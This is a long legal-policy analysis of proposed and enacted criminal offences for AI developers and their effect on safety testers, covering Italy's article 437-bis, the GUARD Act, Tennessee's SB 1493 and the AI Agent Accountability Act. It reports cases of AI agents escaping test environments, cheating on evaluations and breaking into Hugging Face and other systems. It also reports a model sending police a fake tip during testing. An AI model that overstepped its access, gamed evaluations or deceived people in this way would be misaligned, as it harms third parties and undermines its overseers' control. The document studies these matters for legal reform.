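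Someone who leaves out a safeguard through gross negligence faces a sentence only a sixth to a third lower than someone who does so intentionally. A five-year maximum would fall to between three years and four months and four years and two months.

Rinaldini supports the high threshold and warns that punishing every technical error would drive the most careful companies out of the market. She also fears that courts will apply the threshold loosely and convict people merely because something went wrong. It is too early to tell whether they will, because there were no well-known prosecutions in the offence's first two months.

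While the decree was still a draft, Piva noted in *AI* that professional users were at risk as well as developers. The final text, which the government approved on 4 August, changed how the decree treats professional users. Rinaldini reports that a separate rule now covers those who intentionally leave out human oversight.

#### What the Italian offence means for tests

Neither Rinaldini nor the government's report describes an exception for testing, but the requirement of concrete danger excludes much of the testing that such an exception would cover. A team that switches off a medical model's safeguards in a sealed laboratory has left out safety measures but endangered nobody. If the team connects the same model to a live hospital ward, it may commit the offence before any patient is harmed.

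Article 437-bis would often not apply in Case B, where a capable agent escapes a test environment. A general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because it is good at hacking, and breaking into a company that hosts AI models does not obviously threaten life or State security. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the offence for both reasons. The result would be different if the escaped agent was built to manage a power grid and began switching off substations.

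The article's second paragraph poses a greater risk to outside testers. It punishes anyone else who intentionally alters how a high-risk system works and so creates a concrete danger. The sentence is two to six years, or three to ten in more serious cases. The government added this offence to cover attackers who have no lawful control of the system, and thought it illogical to punish a careless developer but not a saboteur. A researcher who plants a hidden instruction to see whether a hospital's live AI system will follow it has arguably altered how the system works, and the article does not take her good motive into account.

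She would get little help from the rest of Italian law. Siracusa (2026) reports in *L'Italia non protegge gli hacker etici* that a new national policy invites researchers to report flaws but does not legally protect those who find them through unauthorised access. Unauthorised access can carry a sentence of up to twelve years.

#### Company records as a defence

Companies are also liable for the Italian offence. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* (2026) explains that a manager or subordinate must have committed it in the company's interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks, or skipping them to launch sooner, can meet this requirement. The fine is 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million, and a court sets the value of each unit partly by the company's finances. Courts can also bar the company from public contracts, subsidies and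 advertising, but the government chose not to let them close the business.

Under Italy's general law on corporate liability, a company can be liable even if nobody can identify the individual offender. Rinaldini thinks this could matter for AI, where different people develop, supply, configure and supervise a system. The rule would make Case B easier to prosecute if a dozen engineers had each contributed a little to the faulty test environment.

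The same law lets a company escape liability if it had adopted and implemented a suitable compliance programme. Rinaldini advises companies to document their safety controls so that they can prove they did so. This partly offsets the incentive to write less down, because a company without test reports will struggle to show that its programme worked in practice. Individual engineers don't have this defence, so they may still prefer not to sign the report.

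### The GUARD Act and simulated minors

Senator Josh Hawley, who later proposed criminal liability for companies whose agents hack, introduced the *GUARD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. The bill mainly covers age checks and AI companions for children, but it would also create two crimes. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee reported a rewritten text on 11 May. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by December.

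The reported text contains two crimes, both of which consist of making a chatbot publicly available. One applies if the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them certain erotic material. The other applies if it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm, violence or homicide. For either crime, the company must know that the chatbot does this or act with "reckless disregard" for that fact. The penalty is a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, with no prison term. The text does not make clear whether a company commits one offence or ten if its chatbot affects ten children.

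The committee limited the crimes to public release, which took most of the work that testers do outside the bill. The original version also punished people who designed or developed a chatbot, and for the sexual offence it was enough that the chatbot posed a risk of soliciting minors. A researcher who deliberately built a harmful chatbot to test a filter could have committed that offence without releasing it.

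The reported text of the GUARD Act contains no clause on testing. Suppose that a company's adult employees pose as 14-year-olds and try to draw an unreleased chatbot into sexual conversation. The test is not a crime under the bill, because the company has not made the chatbot publicly available and no minor, defined as an individual under 18, has taken part. But if the chatbot produces images, the federal laws on abuse images still apply, and the bill gives no defence to them.

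The results carry the greater legal risk. As in Case C, a failed test would help convict a company that released the chatbot anyway, while prosecutors of a competitor that never tested would need other evidence, such as complaints from parents. Once children were using a large company's product, such evidence would soon emerge, but it might not emerge until after the first child had been harmed.

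The Senate could correct this by requiring companies to test before release, or by stating that a failed test is not evidence of recklessness if the company acted on it. The attorney general could not require such tests by regulation, because the bill bars regulations from imposing any requirement on chatbot companies that the bill does not expressly authorise.

### Tennessee's felony for training a companion

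The harshest proposal was Tennessee's SB 1493, which Senator Becky Massey filed in December 2025. It would have made it a crime to knowingly train an AI system to do plainly harmful things, such as encourage suicide or homicide, but also to give emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion, or simulate a human being. The offence would have been a Class A felony, Tennessee's most serious class below first-degree murder, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years.

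The offence in the bill would have applied even if the model harmed no one and was never released to the public. That is particularly bad for safety research, because researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave to study how the behaviour develops or check whether a monitor detects it. A laboratory that trained a model to encourage suicide, kept it offline and used it to improve a crisis filter would have met every element of the offence. The knowledge requirement would not have protected these researchers, because they know what they are training the model to do. The bill does not appear to have become law in this form.

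### How the measures treat testing

| Measure | Conduct | Fault | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (early versions) | Falsely certifying compliance | Knowledge that the statement is false | 4 years | Perjury clause removed, bill vetoed | Final text exempted reasonable evaluation from some duties |
| Britain, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator | Purpose for making; for possession or supply, the defendant must disprove knowledge and cause to suspect | 5 years | Enacted; not in force in late August | Defence for authorised testers, through regulations |
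| Italy, article 437-bis | Leaving out safeguards on a high-risk system and causing concrete danger | Intent or gross negligence | 8 years | In force | No known exception |
| US Senate, GUARD Act | Releasing a chatbot that sexually engages minors or urges them to self-harm or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | $250,000 fine per offence | Reported by committee | No exception, but covers only public release |
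| Tennessee, SB 1493 (as filed) | Training AI for a listed behaviour | Knowledge | 60 years | Apparently not enacted in this form | No exception |

Britain is the only country here that changed existing criminal law so that people could test AI models, and it did so before the new offence took effect. The problem was unusually clear because developers could name the offence that stopped them from running a particular test. Nobody can point to a test that article 437-bis forbids in the same way. If the article affects testing, it will do so by changing what engineers and lawyers decide to investigate and record, and legislators are much less likely to hear about those decisions.

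Italy's government chose gross negligence as the standard because AI development is uncertain. But its report discusses that uncertainty only as a problem for people who build and use AI systems, and does not consider people who look for faults in them. Limiting the offence to concrete danger protects most laboratory work, which probably helps testers more than a narrow exemption with many conditions would. However, it does not stop prosecutors from using the results of that work after a release goes wrong.

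Texas addressed that second problem in its 2025 AI statute, a civil law under which a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including red-teaming. The clause does not itself require the company to fix what it finds, and a criminal statute would need that condition. But it shows that legislators can protect the discovery of a fault in a single sentence, and neither Italy's decree nor the GUARD Act has a similar provision.

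## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and the call for a negligence offence

Italy's decree was still a draft when AI agents under test gave American legislators a reason to consider something similar. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic then searched its own evaluation records and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. By the end of September, the list of targets also included an Australian government health website, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges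 Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

### When the test does the harm

These incidents complicate the argument that the law should leave testers alone. OpenAI was evaluating the models with reduced safeguards, and the agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the evaluation. The test therefore damaged a company that had no part in it, whereas security researchers have long argued that their tests protect the public and do little or no damage.

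The existing protections for good-faith research would not have helped OpenAI either. The Justice Department's charging policy covers people who access a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, and the agents did not enter Hugging Face's systems to make them safer. OpenAI's right to test its own models did not allow it to authorize them to enter someone else's computers.

But if OpenAI had never run the test, its agents might have first shown the same behaviour while working for a customer. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because its staff reviewed old runs after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. A company that feared prosecution for what it might find could have left those records unread.

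### Access that nobody intended

The CFAA seems to cover too little here, although researchers have complained for decades that it covers too much. The offences most likely to apply require either intentional access or, for sending harmful code, intent to cause damage. Robert Morris did not intend his 1988 worm to crash machines, but he did intend it to get into thousands of them. Just Security points out that OpenAI did not intend its agents to get into Hugging Face and had taken steps to contain them.

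Access may be easier to prove than intent. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool. OpenAI itself ran the agents in the Hugging Face case, so a court could find that it accessed Hugging Face's computers through them. But that would not by itself show that OpenAI intended the access, just as a farmer whose bull breaks through a fence has not deliberately trespassed on the neighbour's land.

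Leonard Bailey told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, where he helped develop the policies that steered prosecutors away from charging good-faith researchers. He was also unsure that amending the statute would help, because laws like the CFAA are meant to be technology-neutral.

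Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents, the report would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm saw a place for criminal law, but warned that hacking statutes require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

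Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies can no longer claim they didn't know their agents might break out. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company it happened to could say that, and that a company that lets it happen again after a second, third or fourth incident has acted at least knowingly.

This is a good answer to a company that claims to be surprised, but it doesn't prove that the company knew of any particular break-in. Suppose that one evaluation run in 2,000 ends with an agent inside a stranger's computer, and that a laboratory carries out 10,000 runs a year. The chance of at least one break-in during the year is

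1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%,

so the laboratory can be practically certain that one will happen. For any single run, though, the chance is only 0.05%. A criminal court would normally ask what the defendant knew about the act in the charge. A construction company that can predict a fatal accident from industry statistics has not knowingly killed the worker who falls.

Earlier incidents are much better evidence of recklessness, because they show that the company was aware of the risk. But under the CFAA, recklessness is enough for the damage, not for the access. To use Kajunju's argument, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running an agent with a known tendency to escape amounts to intending the break-in. No prosecutor appears to have tried this by December 2026.

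Less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, lawyers at Ballard Spahr raised the question of CFAA liability in Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), *AI Gone Rogue*. Private plaintiffs face the same difficulty as prosecutors, as well as the 2001 bar on CFAA suits over negligently designed software. An AI developer could now invoke that bar when its own software does the hacking.

A state law may provide the first test. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that LASST is seeking an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".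 California's main access offences also require knowledge, so the court may have to decide whether earlier escapes can establish it. It may first have to decide whether LASST can sue at all, since the right to sue under the statute belongs to the owners and lessees of affected computers and data.

### The Senate hearing

Senator Josh Hawley chaired the September hearing. Two of his five witnesses, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, led organisations that test AI models. Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which outside researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. If a legislature took his advice and also created a new offence, outside researchers would be working inside companies that might be prosecuted for it.

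Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attacker who got into a water facility's control network with guidance from an AI model. Existing law covers that case because the attacker meant to break in. Senators and witnesses discussed both kinds of incident as rogue AI, but only unintended break-ins expose a gap in the CFAA.

Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". That is a principle of compensation, which Congress could adopt without creating a crime. His Republican colleagues mostly emphasised competition with China, while the Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards and reviews.

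### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to their press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Graham reported that day that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it. It is unclear when, or whether, they formally filed it. The bill does not appear to have had a committee vote by December.

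The bill would amend the CFAA to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the fullest account of its terms. Press accounts differ on the fault the bill requires, and the differences would matter a great deal in court.

| Account | When a developer is liable | When an operator is liable |
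|---|---|---|
| Roll Call, on the plan Hawley announced on 29 September | Reckless design | Reckless deployment |
| 葉 | It did not implement reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | It knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |
| Mills | It did not implement reasonable safeguards, and knew or had reason to know of the system's capabilities | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss |

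#### Developers

A test of reckless design would require prosecutors to show that people at the company knew of the risk and ignored it. The later accounts describe something closer to ordinary negligence. They use terms from civil suits, "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards", and neither mentions the gross departure from reasonable care that the Model Penal Code requires for criminal negligence. If those accounts are accurate, the bill sets a lower threshold than Italy's decree, which punishes only gross carelessness.

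The offence would require that the developer knew or should have known what its agent could do. This would exclude very few of the companies that build the most capable models, because after the summer of 2026 any of them should know that its agents may be able to hack. Refusing to test its agents would not protect a developer, because the requirement also covers what it should have known. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

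The difference between negligence and recklessness would probably decide a case like Anthropic's, in which three intrusions came from environments that were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Failing to clear up a misunderstanding that a careful colleague would have cleared up is ordinary negligence. It is recklessness only if someone realised that the environment might be open and went ahead. Prosecutors would have a better chance of proving recklessness in OpenAI's case because of the reported warnings from earlier escapes.

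#### Operators

The wording for operators is more confusing. In 葉's account, the operator knows about the harm the agent will do, while in Mills's the operator may know only that the agent is running. The first version would cover very few people beyond those who already violate the CFAA, but the second could cover anyone whose agent misbehaves. Both accounts also apply "recklessly" to the agent, and no court has a settled way to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk. Hawley's earlier phrase, "reckless deployment", makes more sense because it describes the human's decision.

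This wording especially matters to outside evaluators. METR or a university laboratory that runs a company's model on its own machines would probably count as an operator, and one that retrains an open model might also count as a developer. They would face the same offence as the largest AI companies, usually with much less money to spend on containment.

#### Penalties and exemptions

Roll Call reported that the bill is also meant to make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. Murphy said that executives could face prison. If the bill uses the CFAA's existing scale for accidental and reckless damage, a careless developer would face at most one or five years in prison for a first offence, depending on the clause and the harm.

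None of these accounts mentions an exemption for authorised testing or good-faith research. Someone who uses an agent to test a customer's network with permission may not need one, because hacking under the CFAA requires a lack of authorisation. The legal risk arises when the agent goes beyond the systems the customer has listed.

According to 葉, the bill would also let both the federal and state attorneys general prosecute developers and operators. Testers could then face prosecution by up to fifty state attorneys general who have never promised to leave good-faith research alone.

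### Treating the agent as an employee

Ohm's exercise of swapping one word for another resembles a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which Slabe calls an "elegant repair". Diamantis would extend to AI systems the American rule that makes companies guilty of their employees' crimes. He argues that the law should stop assuming that a company can act only through people. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's own. A court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

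This approach is attractive mainly because it wouldn't need a new offence for each kind of harm. Fraud, price-fixing and hacking laws would apply to AI systems as they do to staff, and courts could make the change without waiting for Congress. The approach would also remove the incentive to avoid liability through automation. A bank that is liable for its traders' frauds should not escape liability by replacing the traders with software that commits the same frauds.

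The approach works less well for agents that escape. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, and their cheating on the evaluation spoiled the result OpenAI wanted. A prosecutor could answer that courts have convicted companies for crimes their employees committed against instructions, and that the agents were trying, in a perverse way, to do the task OpenAI had set. Even so, control and benefit are much easier to show for a trading system than for a test that has gone wrong.

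Slabe objects that a company's precautions would not affect its guilt, because the crime would simply be the company's own act. This matters particularly to red teams, who deliberately provoke bad behaviour and need the law to consider how carefully they contained it. Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern, since METR has described such investigations as complex and expensive. The first serious intrusion might not count as a pattern at all, however careless the company was.

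### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there. He would punish the company for failing to prevent the harm, so nobody would have to decide what an AI system intended. He bases the proposal on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation commits that offence if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

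Under Slabe's version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so an evaluation could count. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. An outsider can't easily reconstruct what thousands of agents did or how the company configured its test machines. The company can produce its logs, plans and safety reviews, and the prosecution would examine its safeguards in public.

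He also argues that damages are not enough. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but worked with it to repair the damage, which was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Civil law relies on victims to sue, so it may never examine the most important incidents. A conviction also condemns the conduct publicly, and the court can then order the defendant to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

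This design would give companies some reason to test their agents and keep the records, because a company that had never tested would have little evidence of due diligence. The offence applies only to a company that both developed and deployed the system, so an outside evaluator running someone else's model would not normally commit it. Slabe's article proposes no personal liability for engineers, which would give them less reason to avoid putting their doubts in writing than a law that could send them to prison.

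#### Thresholds and burdens

Slabe says that the damage in the summer's incidents was contained, so if Congress set the damage threshold high enough to spare small accidents, the offence might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the proposal. But with a low threshold, a university laboratory could face a criminal trial over a brief lapse in care.

Moving the burden of proof to the defendant is also harder in the United States than in Britain. The Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime, though legislatures may make the defendant prove a separate defence. Slabe describes his proposal as, in substance, "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". A defence lawyer would therefore argue that negligence is really an element of the crime, so the prosecution must prove it.

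Slabe cites two American precedents, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of executives for violations they had not personally committed. Both cases involved misdemeanours under food and drug law. Park, who ran a supermarket chain with rodents in a warehouse, was fined $250. Slabe's other example, the crime of failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, requires the failure to be wilful. None of these examples is close authority for convicting a company of a serious offence because it could not prove that it took care.

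Slabe thinks that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". Supporters of hacking laws once gave similar assurances that relied on prosecutors' discretion. His assurance is stronger, because a company could argue the defence in court whatever the prosecutor thought. But a jury would judge the company's precautions knowing they had failed, and experts still disagree about how to contain a capable agent.

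### Ways to act without a new crime

Congress and the states could respond to the intrusions without creating a new crime. Ordinary negligence law already requires companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm, though enforcing it depends on someone suing. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that more frequent incidents could make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. That would help a civil plaintiff more than a prosecutor under the CFAA, who must prove intent, which is much harder to prove than foreseeability. California has also passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm, as Mills describes.

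State attorneys general can act when victims do not. In August, Alabama and 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, saying it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama then opened its own investigation and subpoenaed the company. California's attorney general began an inquiry on 30 September. Vivian Dong of LASST told MLex (2026) that state laws on unfair or deceptive practices are promising because they are flexible, for example in a false-advertising case. Ohm suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could use its similar powers.

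These laws were written mainly to protect customers, and Hugging Face did not complain that OpenAI had misled it as a customer. A false-advertising case would depend on what the company had said about its safety, so a developer that promised very little might face less legal risk than one that published detailed commitments and broke one. A claim of unfair conduct avoids that problem, but it requires applying an older legal test to a new kind of accident.

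#### Liability without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has compared frontier AI development to keeping wild animals. The keeper of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Weil would apply the same rule, strict civil liability, to AI developers. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), he warned that unless the law changes, there might be nobody to hold responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

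Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, takes this approach and would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Ohm recommended a narrower version, limited to serious physical injury or death. He also proposed amending the CFAA to let consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack.

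Strict liability helps testers in a way its supporters rarely emphasise. If a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault, a memo warning of danger adds little to the case, so a developer has less reason to avoid writing one. The developer also has a financial reason to find the danger before it causes harm. But the memo could matter to a claim for punitive damages, and a small laboratory might be unable to buy insurance for risky evaluations.

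The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is closer to existing product law. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over harm those systems cause, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. One of its tests is whether a developer failed to exercise reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Critics could make that complaint more strongly about a criminal offence with a similar test.

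#### Duties checked before an accident

Other proposals would check companies' precautions in advance. In September, senators were considering a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

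In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write security standards for AI agents that would be voluntary for most organisations (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Courts could use these standards to judge what counts as "reasonable safeguards", though the standards themselves would not punish anyone. Without such standards, a negligence offence would leave each jury to decide how a laboratory should seal a test environment.

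The White House has preferred voluntary commitments and lawsuits to new rules. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

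#### What a crime would add

These alternatives weaken the argument for a new crime but do not defeat it. Slabe is right that courts may never examine an incident like the one at Hugging Face through private lawsuits. But attorneys general and regulators can investigate without the victim's help, and LASST is suing for an order restraining OpenAI, which does not require a criminal case. A criminal offence would mainly add public condemnation and, in Murphy's version, the threat of prison. That threat might influence executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. People who run tests and record what went wrong would face the same threat unless legislators drafted the offence to exclude them.

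*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. The current Congress has very little time left to do so. Any bill it has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Hawley and Murphy would have to start again. Before the November midterms, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the House, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their victory makes such a committee more likely, and it could demand the internal records that would show whether any of the companies had been reckless.

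## Drafting a negligence offence for AI developers

In 2018, eight years before Hawley and Murphy announced their bill, a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code drafted a negligence offence for software. It suggested up to a year in prison for anyone who made, altered or used a computer program so rashly or negligently that it endangered life or was likely to injure somebody, even if nobody was hurt. The committee offered the wording only as a starting point and called legislation "premature", partly because no other country had such an offence and adopting one might make it harder for Singapore to attract leading AI companies. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) added that the draft did not spell out the duties it imposed, so fear of prosecution might keep developers from releasing useful systems.

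The Singapore draft covered every programmer, applied even when no harm resulted, and left courts to decide how much care was required. Congress and the courts had already had problems with scope, harm and undefined terms under the CFAA.

### Whom the offence covers

The CFAA was narrow in 1986, but within ten years it covered nearly every networked computer and applied to many researchers Congress had never had in mind. An offence covering every "AI developer" would be that broad from the start, and would include a student who retrains a small open model on a laptop.

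A size threshold avoids this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models, would apply only to AI companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026). In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) suggested a similar limit on civil liability for harm done with stolen or openly published models, because the largest developers have the resources to secure their models. Large laboratories also have teams to deal with unclear legal standards, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) points out, but small firms may not.

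One objection to limiting the offence to large developers is that a small company can rent computers and run an agent that hacks as well as a large laboratory's. Revenue is a poor measure of size, since a laboratory may have raised billions of dollars and have nothing to sell, so spending on AI development would be better. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly because developers keep learning to train stronger models with less of it.

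A legislature could instead cover whoever controls the agent. For self-driving cars, Britain's law commissions proposed making a single company responsible, one that had done enough of the safety assessment to vouch for it and had the money to fix faults. Control is a sensible test because only the people running an agent can seal its environment or switch it off. Control alone would also cover METR and other outside evaluators, but requiring both size and control would leave them out. A small evaluator whose carelessness hurt someone would still face civil claims and the ordinary criminal law, including manslaughter if the person died.

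#### Open models and people who modify them

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't monitor or stop the copies, so a criminal duty to contain them would amount to a ban on open release. But if the offence applied only to companies that keep control of their models, developers could escape it by publishing the weights. Arnold noticed a similar incentive in proposals to penalise companies that let thieves steal their weights, since a company could avoid the penalty by publishing them first. The law should probably require developers to test a model and deal with serious dangers before release, and to contain it only for as long as they control it.

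Outside testers often modify open models, for instance by removing safeguards to see what the models can do without them. Under the AI LEAD Act, the civil bill Hawley and Durbin introduced in 2025, companies that deploy a model may be liable for unauthorized modifications, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. That rule is reasonable in a dispute over who pays for a broken product. In a criminal statute, a similar rule could give a researcher who changed a model for a week-long experiment the same duties as the company that built it. The statute should therefore not treat someone as a developer only because they modified a model.

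### What the company must do

An American court can strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A court threw out Lori Drew's conviction for vagueness because what counted as a crime would have depended on a website's terms.

"Reasonable safeguards" would probably survive a vagueness challenge. In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under competition law, and Justice Holmes observed that people often have to judge a matter of degree correctly or face punishment. In 1921 the court struck down a wartime law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because the law set no standard for a fair price. But in a 2015 ruling against a vague sentencing law, it said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as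 "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

English law has faced the same complaint. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors argued that gross negligence manslaughter was circular, because jurors had to convict if they thought the conduct was bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal answered that jurors decide whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the conduct is criminal. Many academic lawyers still find the test circular.

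An engineer setting up a test needs more guidance than the constitution requires a criminal law to give. The Singapore Academy of Law gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that soon repeated the abuse Twitter users fed it. If Tay had caused a serious injury, it would be hard to say what a careful company should have done other than not launch it. Congress did not define "authorization" in the CFAA, and the Supreme Court settled only part of its meaning 35 years later.

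A statute can give developers more notice by listing their duties, such as testing an agent for dangerous abilities, keeping it inside permitted systems, monitoring it, and responding to warnings. AI Frontiers warns that emphasising procedure can produce "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork without making anything safer. That risk is lower if each duty requires reasonable steps towards a result. The duty to contain an agent would then require measures that work against current agents, and paperwork alone would not satisfy it.

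#### Standards that can change

Companies' own safety frameworks can help define reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when developers publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to standards, they strengthen the case that those standards are reasonable care. The paper also cites a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the court found this careless even though few other tugs had them. A company therefore cannot excuse a careless practice by showing that it is common in its industry.

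Prosecuting a company for breaking the promises in its own published framework would be a mistake, because the easiest way to comply would be to promise less. A court can more fairly use the framework as evidence of what the industry knows how to do. If four of five laboratories cut their test machines off from the internet, the fifth will struggle to argue that this was impractical.

Official standards, such as those that NIST would write under the Stop Rogue AI Act, give clearer notice. Arnold recommended letting an expert agency update developers' duties. The offence can refer to whatever standard was in force when the company acted, so that the duties change when the standard is updated. A 1911 Supreme Court ruling allows Congress to make it a crime to breach an agency's regulations, though a standard written by a private body would be easier to challenge.

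The effect of meeting a standard is harder to decide. Giannini compares three legal models for self-driving cars in *Negligence Failures And Negligence Fixes* and finds that bright lines between liability and immunity are a common theme. Immunity gives companies certainty and a good reason to comply, but it also protects a company that knows the standard has missed a danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving developers in a private certification scheme either immunity or a presumption in their favour. This protection would cover only civil claims over users' misuse and would not affect liability under statutes.

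Since 1974, British workplace safety law has treated a company's departure from an approved code of practice as a breach unless the company shows that it met its duty in another way. In an American criminal trial, this presumption would raise the same constitutional doubt as Slabe's reversed burden of proof. A jury could instead treat the standard as evidence for either side.

American workplace law shows that an offence limited to breaches of specific rules can produce few prosecutions. An employer commits the federal crime if it wilfully breaks a particular safety standard and a worker dies. Breaching the general duty to keep a workplace safe is not enough. Prosecutors brought only about a hundred such cases in the law's first fifty years, so although employers had clear notice of what was criminal, hardly any had reason to fear prosecution.

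### What harm triggers it

The CFAA offence that troubles researchers most does not require harm, and neither did the British offence of which Cuthbert was convicted. The case for omitting a harm requirement is stronger for AI developers. Suppose two laboratories leave the same gap in a test environment. One laboratory's agent gets into a hospital's network, while the other's never finds the gap. The laboratories were equally careless, so it seems unfair for only the unlucky one to have committed a crime. An offence based on breach of duty alone would also let prosecutors act before anyone was harmed.

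But when there is no victim, the evidence of a breach will usually come from the company itself, so the company would have good reason not to look for gaps that nobody had exploited.

Italy's requirement of concrete danger is a compromise, but experts are likely to disagree about what an agent might have done next, which is much harder to reconstruct than what a burning machine might have done. The rule would also criminalize some near misses, which are what safety engineers most need to hear about.

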